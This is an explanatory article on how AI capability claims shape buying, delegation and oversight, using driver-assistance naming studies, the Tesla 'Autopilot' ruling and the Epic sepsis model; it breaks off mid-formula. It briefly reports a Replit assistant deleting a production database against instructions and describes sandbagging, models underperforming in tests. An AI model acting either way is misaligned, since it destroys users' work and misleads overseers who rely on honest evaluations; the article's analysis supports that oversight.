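# How descriptions of AI capabilities shape deployment and oversight, and how to describe capabilities accurately

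## What a capability description is and which decisions rest on it

A capability description states what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Vendors use these descriptions in advertising, developers publish them with new models, researchers base them on test results, and governments refer to them in law. They range from a product name or an accuracy rate on a sales page to long technical documents about whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Most recent descriptions concern large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code, and AI agents, which combine such a model with tools like a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks.

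The people who act on these statements often cannot test the system themselves. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, warned that high-stakes decisions on regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of test results.

### The parts of a capability claim

Suppose a vendor offers an accounts office an assistant that "reads invoices with 99% accuracy". Although the claim sounds exact, the office would need several more facts to check it or to tell whether it applies to its own invoices. The table lists those facts for this invented product.

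| Part of the claim | A full answer |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.1 of the assistant |
| Configuration | Standard settings, text-recognition tool on, no human correction |
| Tasks | Entering the supplier, date and amount from 1,000 typed English invoices |
| Performance | Correct in 99% of attempts |
| Reliability | Correct on all five attempts for 97% of the invoices |
| Comparison | Two trained clerks got 98% of the same invoices right |
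| Date | Tests in March 2026 |

Configuration covers the model version, its reasoning mode (whether and for how long the model works through intermediate steps before it answers), the prompts and tools, the computing budget, and the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. Changing any of these can change the result.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts a 2018 dispute over the confidence threshold in Rekognition, the facial recognition product that Amazon sold to police departments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. Yet its own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, the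 advice to change the threshold was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client did not know that the default needed changing. A police department could learn very little from a figure for Rekognition's accuracy without knowing the threshold used to measure it.

Safety researchers want similar detail. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask that reports of safety tests state the system version, the environment, the task, the criteria for success and how testers tried to bring out the model's best performance (the elicitation procedure). They also ask for the assumptions used to judge risk from the observed behaviour. A buyer also needs to know how well people do the same task, since a score of 99% is poor if clerks reach 99.9%.

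### Capability, performance and reliability

Testers observe a system's performance, meaning its results on a particular set of tasks, and have to infer its capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that any one task draws on several abilities, so a sound inference needs results from varied tasks and some understanding of how the ability being measured affects performance on each one.

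*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". A system "tries" in this sense if its output is best described as aiming at the task, whether or not it has intentions. Under this definition, a refusal or an answer to a different question is not evidence of inability.

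A single test result, whether a success or a failure, proves little about a capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns suitable probabilities to the possible answers.

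Elicitation can change a model's score without changing the model. For example, a model may score higher in arithmetic when it is given a calculator program. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that differences in elicitation changed the results on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

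Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all runs from the share of tasks that an agent completes on every run. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A completes eight of the tasks on all five runs and always fails the other two. Agent B completes each task on four of its five runs. Both succeed on 80% of runs, but the share of tasks completed on every run is 80% for A and zero for B. An office could give A its eight tasks and keep the other two, but it would have to check all of B's work.

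Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference on 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two sets, one of general work with web pages and files and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, and hardly at all on the general tasks. The reliability score combined consistency, robustness to small changes and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two sets of tasks and one scaffold for each, so it cannot show how reliable any given product is, but it gives buyers good reason not to infer reliability from an accuracy score.

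### Benchmarks and construct validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key. It is meant to measure the ability to reason through several mathematical steps. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is claimed to measure.

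*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how validity can fail even when every question is sound. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's marks on it would not predict its success with larger numbers. The paper reviews 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks. Of these, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The other benchmarks may still be valid, but readers have less evidence for judging them.

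*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that the ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, matched their ranking on reasoning tests more closely than their ranking on other bias tests. Someone who chose a model for its BBQ accuracy may have picked a better reasoner and learned little about its bias.

### From a model to a deployed system

Most benchmark scores measure a model, but most customers buy a system, which is one or more models together with other components, such as a chat interface, content filters or a document search. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes between the model's benchmark answers, the outputs of an application built on the model, the work after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences of using that work. Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to the next.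 For example, a model may do well on legal questions that come with the relevant text, and a law firm may separately find that its lawyers write sound memos with an application. Both findings can be correct even if the benchmark result provides no evidence for the firm's finding.

Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, reasoning that the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. Reynolds reports that researchers who later tested the tools found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had based their claim on how they built the tools, but a customer could easily take it for a measured result.

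### The decisions

For most organisations, the first decision is whether to buy a system, and a wrong choice can be expensive. According to Raji and colleagues, MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson system after years of work and $62 million in spending had produced no results. They allow that Watson may have been able to help with specific tasks, but IBM had sold it as a cure for the problems of health care in general.

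Users then decide what to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A related decision is how much of the output a person should review. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant where somebody approves each output, but unacceptable where the output is the final action.

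Developers use capability descriptions to make release decisions. Many have committed to stronger safeguards for models that reach a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Regulators rely on similar evidence. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. This classification brings significantly more obligations for the developer (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*), so if the benchmarks do not track the risk, the obligations fall on the wrong models.

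### Four errors

An overstated description attributes more ability to a system than the evidence supports. ScaleFactor, a start-up, attracted investors with software that it said could replace accountants for small businesses. Raji and colleagues report that, according to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Descriptions can also understate what a system, or AI in general, can do. This often results from weak elicitation, as when a tester gives a model no tools and concludes from its failure that it can't do the task.

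Overgeneralisation means extending a correct result to tasks or conditions that nobody tested. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer some competence at textbook linear algebra, but a much bigger leap to infer mathematical reasoning at the level of a human expert. Microsoft overgeneralised in 2018 when it claimed that its Chinese-to-English translation was as accurate as that of humans. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold for whole documents or in comparison with expert translators.

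A description is stale if people still use it after the systems have changed. According to Bengio and colleagues in the safety report of February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, so the older figure was too low by a factor of three. Sceptical judgements go stale too. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called worries about humans losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". By July 2026 Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, listed abilities that undermine human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. The 2022 judgement was about the systems of that time, but a reader who sees it without the date will think it is about present ones.

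### When human review pays

A small calculation shows how a wrong description turns into a wrong decision. Let an unchecked error cost L and occur with probability p, and let review cost c per item and catch every error. Without review the expected loss per item is pL. Review therefore pays when

pL > c.

If an undetected error costs the accounts office $200 and a check costs $5, then at the claimed error rate of 1% the expected loss is $2 per invoice, and checking looks wasteful. But if the office receives many photographed or handwritten invoices, on which the assistant does worse, the true rate might be 8%. The expected loss would then be $16 per invoice, and an office that dropped its checks would lose $11 more per invoice than it would have by checking, or $110,000 over 10,000 invoices.

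If the two rates were reversed, the office would hear 8% and keep its clerks checking at $5 an invoice to avoid an average loss of only $2. It would waste $3 an invoice, or $30,000 over the same 10,000 invoices.

Needless review wastes at most c, here $5 an item, while skipping needed review can cost up to L − c, here $195. So when errors are expensive and checks are cheap, overstating a capability can do more harm than understating it. A wrong error rate changes the decision only when the claimed and true rates fall on opposite sides of c/L, here 2.5%, so an office told the rate is 1% when it is 2% still makes the right choice.

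In practice, reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a fraction q of the errors, review is worthwhile when qpL is greater than c. At the 8% error rate, it is no longer worthwhile once q falls below about 31%. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, lowers q, and a claim of near-perfect accuracy probably strengthens that bias.

An average can also mislead when it is accurate. Suppose the overall error rate really is 1%, but every error falls on handwritten invoices, which make up a fifth of the total. The error rate among those is 5% and the expected loss is $10 each, so the office should check the handwritten invoices and leave the rest alone. It could not work this out from the 99% figure.

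### Useful and dangerous abilities

For the office, overestimating the assistant was the worse mistake, because people tend to remove checks when a useful ability is overstated. With a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, underestimating the model is usually worse, because a developer who believes the model lacks the ability has little reason to build safeguards against its use. The opposite mistakes also do harm. Underestimating a useful ability leads to unnecessary review, and overestimating a dangerous one leads to restrictions on a system that people could have used safely.

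The harm from weak testing therefore depends on the ability being tested. Too little effort at elicitation may lead an office to keep clerks it does not need, or, in a weapons test, lead a developer to release a model without protection. Even thorough testing does not fully solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues explain in the safety report that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. Some models may also perform below their ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The Singapore document accordingly treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

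Some AI capabilities are both useful and dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software can help companies repair them and attackers exploit them. An exaggerated description of this ability could therefore lead a company to drop its manual security checks and a government to restrict the model, both without good reason.

Critics of a technology can exaggerate too. Raji and colleagues borrow the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on the inflated claims it attacks. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, whose product became notorious as a tool for influencing voters, although it was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores to individuals. They worry that policymakers who prepare for products that work too well will neglect people who are harmed because a product doesn't work.

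## What people infer from a product's name or a few good answers

The calculation for the accounts office assumed that people act on what a vendor tells them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from studies of drivers, because researchers can brief them differently and then film their hands and feet. Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches while a person supervises, and manufacturers have sold them under names as different as "Driving Assistant Plus" and "Autopilot".

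### Levels of driving automation

Engineers describe how much supervision a driving system needs using standard levels from 0 to 5, defined by SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, place the key distinction between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the person is always driving, even with both hands off the wheel, whereas from Level 3 the car drives itself while the automated mode is on.

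| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed at the same time | Watch the road throughout, ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
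| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

A system's operational design domain is the limited set of conditions its makers designed it for or in which it may operate. In 2018, the domain of Cadillac's Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, was divided, controlled-access highways included in the system's own map. On those roads it could stay in its lane and slow down behind other traffic, but it could not change lanes or swerve around an obstacle.

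A driver who reads "Level 2, on mapped divided highways" knows who has to watch the road and where the system works, but not how well it works. Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot were both Level 2 systems, but Autopilot could change lanes when the driver pressed a button. Autopilot also checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel, while Super Cruise used a camera pointed at the driver's eyes. A vehicle with a higher level can also be less versatile. A Level 4 shuttle confined to a city centre needs no supervision there, but it can use far fewer roads than a Level 2 car.

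### What drivers infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, tested what drivers infer from a driving system's name. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura), Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and ProPilot Assist (Nissan). They gave only the system's name, without the brand or a description, and asked whether various behaviours would be safe while the system was on.

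Among drivers who heard the name Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other system names. Autopilot also had the highest shares of drivers who considered it safe to text, make phone calls, read or watch the scenery. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Each name drew about 800 answers, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

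Names could also lead people to underestimate a system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of respondents thought hands-off driving would be safe with it.

The survey measured opinions about systems that few respondents had used, and people who said by telephone that a nap would be safe might not take one. Some respondents may also have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's product and answered from what they had heard about the company. The result therefore shows what the name suggested to American drivers in 2018, which may partly reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the word itself.

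### One car, two briefings

Singer and Jenness ran an on-road study with 90 licensed drivers from around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before. They covered the logos on a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise, then told half of the drivers about a system called "DriveAssist" and the other half about one called "AutonoDrive". Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third saw a demonstration on the road. Each driver then answered questions, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered many of the same questions again.

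Both briefings contained the same safety information and neither contained anything false, but they differed in emphasis. The DriveAssist booklet stressed the driver's responsibility and showed a driver with hands in lap, near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with hands behind head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until the section on limitations, which he read quickly and flatly.

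After the briefing, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, including a deer walking towards the lane and a neighbouring car moving into it. In most of these situations, the system would probably not have done enough to avoid one. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving.

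| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, after the drive, that the system did not respond to cars at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| The same, over all filmed stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Share of time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

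The evidence on emergencies is weaker. Near the end of the mapped road, the system handed control back without advance notice, and the researchers timed how long drivers took to grasp the wheel. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), in a fact sheet of the same title, told the public that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer (23%, versus 6% of the other group). But the full report had chosen a four-second cut-off in advance, and found no significant difference between the groups using it (p = 0.22). Researchers also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut some of the times short. A German simulator study that Singer and Jenness cite found a clearer effect with a Level 3 system: drivers who had read trust-promoting material reacted more slowly to a critical handover and crashed more often.

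Where drivers' confidence changed significantly after a drive in the car, it rose. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve went from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The route was easy, in dry weather and daylight with light traffic, so the drivers met little that could correct a wrong impression. An earlier simulator study of adaptive cruise control, by Beggiato and Krems, found the opposite. People who read an overstated description lost trust over three drives and ended up trusting the system less than those who had read an accurate one. Experience probably corrects an overstatement only when it includes situations the system cannot handle.

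The name, pictures, wording and tone all changed together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name. It does show that a description with no false statements can leave people with false beliefs. Recognising the exaggeration gave little protection, since the AutonoDrive group overrated the system even though 42% of its members thought the name oversold it.

### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

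California regulators had to decide when a product's name becomes a false statement. Tesla sold its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and, in a more advanced version, "Full Self-Driving Capability". The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that from May 2021 Tesla's website combined these labels with the claim that the system was designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That phrase would fit Level 4 or 5 on the SAE scale, but the cars required a driver to supervise throughout.

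The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla then replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found in November that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were both misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed to suspend each licence for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the suspension of the dealer licence would begin.

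At the hearing Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge was not persuaded and wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The California DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla renamed the feature "Traffic Aware Cruise Control" and began to use the "(Supervised)" label consistently. Although Tesla had already made these changes, it sued in the Superior Court of California to overturn the false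 advertising ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In the complaint, dated 13 February, its lawyers called the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", and maintained that customers had not been misled.

The experiments are relevant to Tesla's claim about its customers, though none sampled Tesla buyers. In Tesla's favour, its user manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, and nearly everyone in Singer and Jenness's study understood that they had to pay attention. But a driver can know this rule and still believe that the car will brake for a vehicle cutting in, and a name like AutonoDrive seems to encourage that belief. The IIHS survey suggests that the name "Autopilot" led many people to misjudge even the basic rule about paying attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board named overreliance on Autopilot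 as a factor in a fatal crash, and one of its members worried that the name might lead drivers to stop paying attention, but an investigation cannot establish what that driver would have done with a differently named car.

A more accurate description would have been "driver assistance that steers and controls speed on the following roads, while the driver watches the road at all times". "Traffic Aware Cruise Control" at least names a function. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" now mentions supervision, but the words "Full Self-Driving" still describe a different product. Neither name gives the operational design domain.

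### Generalising from one answer to another

A chatbot that takes questions on any subject has no obvious operational design domain, and its users often work out what it is good for by trying it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people who see a model handle one question judge how likely it is to get another right. The paper calls this mapping the human generalization function.

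The function matters because people choose the questions that they give to a model. A benchmark fixes the questions in advance and computes

Σ p(x) t(x),

where p(x) is the share of question x in the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, the relevant sum is

Σ h(x | f) t(x),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those that people decide to give to model f. A better model has more correct answers, which raises the sum. But it may also lead people to hand over more questions that it gets wrong, which lowers it.

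The paper illustrates this with two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. In an example with invented numbers, a user has 100 questions in each of these three subjects. The user works out that A is good for arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing B solve a hard calculus problem, the user concludes that it can do mathematics, gives it all 300 questions, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

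If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, B is worth 200 − 100k to this user and A is worth 100. B is therefore the worse choice whenever k is greater than 1, even though it can answer everything that A can and more. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that whenever one model correctly answers everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing questions under which the weaker model performs better. The theorem shows only that a reversal is possible, so they then measured how people actually generalise.

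The researchers took 16,347 questions from two benchmarks, covering 79 tasks that range from law to logic puzzles. Online participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not revise their estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgements.

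People's generalisations were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the model's answer was right. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that people would revise their beliefs after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one.

The researchers then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. A model scores higher when the predicted confidence is high for answers it gets right and low for answers it gets wrong. The weight on wrong answers is adjustable, and each weight corresponds to a user who relies on the model only above a certain confidence threshold. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99%, it had the worst, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

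The last two figures differ only slightly, and their order may be partly due to chance, since each score is based on 500 sampled pairs. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and roughly equals the average probability people gave to the model being wrong on those questions. People would therefore have given GPT-4 slightly more than a 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about the same. The evidence is stronger that people were too optimistic about every model on the questions it failed, and that GPT-4's greater ability did not make its failures easier to predict.

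Some of these failures are surprising. Llama-2, another of the models, correctly tracked which position each player held in a described football match but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. It also correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a short arithmetic problem wrong.

No participant handed any work to a model, so the claim about what people "choose to use them for" relies on BERT to estimate people's beliefs and on those beliefs to estimate their choices. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The models are now several generations old. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions, which reduces the damage from misplaced confidence but may give people even less practice at spotting where the remaining mistakes are.

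### Human difficulty and human preferences

People may make these errors because they judge a machine as they would a person. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn to add fractions first. A language model's abilities need not follow that order. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) summarises 2024 work by Dreyfuss and Raux as finding that people project human notions of difficulty and ability onto language models, to which those notions do not apply. An example from Vafa and colleagues fits this explanation. When a model correctly answered an easy question about colours, people were unlikely to change their minds about whether it could answer a hard chemistry question, but they were more likely to do so when it got the easy question wrong.

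He and colleagues looked for a similar projection in decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take. For these decisions, the question is whether an AI system would choose as its user would, not whether it can do the task. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States, who made nine choices with small sums of money at stake. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

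The predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's. Participants gave away an average of 27 out of 100 tokens to a stranger and expected the chatbot to give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, 57% of participants cooperated. They expected the chatbot to cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time. Across the nine problems, people's average prediction moved only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the model's.

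Participants also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. A participant who gave away ten tokens more than average expected the chatbot to give about 3.5 more. This held for a new problem that participants had not faced, so they were not simply repeating a number they remembered. People who used AI more often did not predict more accurately. Another 300 people, who predicted the choices of other humans, projected their own preferences to a similar degree but came much closer to the true averages, presumably because other humans resemble them.

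The paper uses a mathematical model to work out how such beliefs would affect delegation. One result is that improving an AI system can leave its user worse off. Suppose that the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the user's ideal, that a default choice loses 1 on average, and that studying the problem takes more effort than it is worth. An AI system that misses the ideal by 6 would lose 36. A user who perceives only a fifth of that distance expects a miss of 1.2 and a loss of 1.44, and sensibly keeps to the default. If the developer then improves the system so that it misses by only 4, the user expects a miss of 0.8 and a loss of 0.64, delegates the decision, and loses 16 instead of the default's average of 1.

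A fifth is at the upper end of what the experiment found, so the perceptual error in this example is realistic. The delegation is hypothetical, because participants could not let the chatbot decide. The researchers also had GPT-4o answer without intermediate reasoning, which may have affected its choices. They expect that newer models may behave more as people predict, but that individuals will keep projecting their own tastes, since two users with opposite preferences cannot both be right about the same answer.

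### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people's beliefs about an AI affect what they delegate to it. In the study, 240 Americans worked with what appeared to be a single AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct solution, and then estimated the assistant's chance of being right the next time.

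Participants whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher had nearly a fifth higher odds of delegating to it, while those more confident in their own ability delegated less. Expectations also carried over between tasks that had little in common. A participant who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers varied the order of the tasks, so they could check that this was not just a difference between optimists and pessimists. The assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, as long as the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs.

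The paper's rational benchmark is a user who judges the system afresh on each task, which seems too strict. The same system did all three tasks, so someone who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to expect less of it elsewhere. A carry-over of three points in ten may be a reasonable guess for someone who doesn't know how the system's abilities are related. It becomes a mistake when better information is available, such as an accuracy figure for the new task.

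People were also slow to learn within a task. The researchers compared each revision with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would prescribe given how firmly the participant held the initial belief. Consider a user who thinks the assistant is right 60% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if it came from four earlier observations. After one wrong answer the estimate should change by

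(0 − 0.60) / (4 + 1) = −0.12,

which takes it down to 48%. Participants moved in the right direction but on average only about half as far, so this user would stop at 54%.

Slow revision makes the first description more important, because a user whose first estimate is too high will take longer to correct it. Biswas and colleagues did not vary the description, but they found that initial estimates differed a good deal between people. Each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial estimate about 8 points higher. Participants who knew more about AI also started higher. These users had unusually good conditions for learning, because they saw the right answer after every round. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal or medical advice may not find out for months whether it was right, if at all.

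### From individuals to organisations

All of these experiments tested people on their own. Most were drivers or online workers who earned small sums and faced no lasting consequences. In a company or a hospital, one person may read the vendor's description and sign the contract, another uses the system, and a third checks its output. A sceptical reviewer might correct an enthusiastic buyer's mistaken belief, but a buyer who has accepted an inflated claim may also set the review rules for everyone else, which could spread the mistake. The experiments don't show which outcome is more common.

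There is less direct evidence about organisations. MD Anderson's spending on Watson suggests that a large institution can commit to a product that disappoints, but we cannot tell from one case how much the sales description mattered compared with everything else that went wrong. Researchers have interviewed people who use benchmark scores at work. An experiment with management consultants came closer to office conditions, and some of the consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a task that did not suit it. A proper test would give many purchasing teams the same trial results under different product names, then compare the contracts and checking rules they chose.

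An organisation can run a larger trial than an individual who forms an opinion from a few good answers. If the invoice assistant fails on 8% of invoices, a clerk who tries it on five has a 66% chance of seeing no mistakes (0.92 to the fifth power). With 50 invoices, the chance falls below 2%. The trial is useful only if its invoices resemble those the office will process, and whoever chooses them has to judge which invoices are alike. A manager who thinks reading is a single skill may test 50 typed invoices and then send handwritten ones through unchecked.

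## Misleading accuracy claims: hospital software and consumer-protection cases

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that American health systems commonly install software for predicting sepsis without first checking it on their own patients. Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want an early warning, and to care whether the vendor's figures are right.

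### What Epic reported

Epic Systems makes electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep patients' charts. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's chart and updates it about every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic developed the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021 it had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, and its documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

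AUC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every patient with sepsis above every patient without it has an AUC of 1. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one patient from each group, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

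AUC measures only the ranking, so it does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is. A hospital cannot use it to tell how many cases the model will catch or how many alerts will be false. In the example, a threshold of 6 would produce two alerts, one of them false, and miss one of the two cases.

### The 2021 validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the sepsis prediction model. They examined about 38,500 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, which means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*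 described the model as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate.

The researchers also evaluated the model's alerts at a threshold score of 6, which Michigan's hospital had adopted and Epic's recommended range included. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it gave no alert, was 83%. It gave alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

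Most of those alerts were false because most patients did not have sepsis. The share of alerts that are right, called the positive predictive value, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

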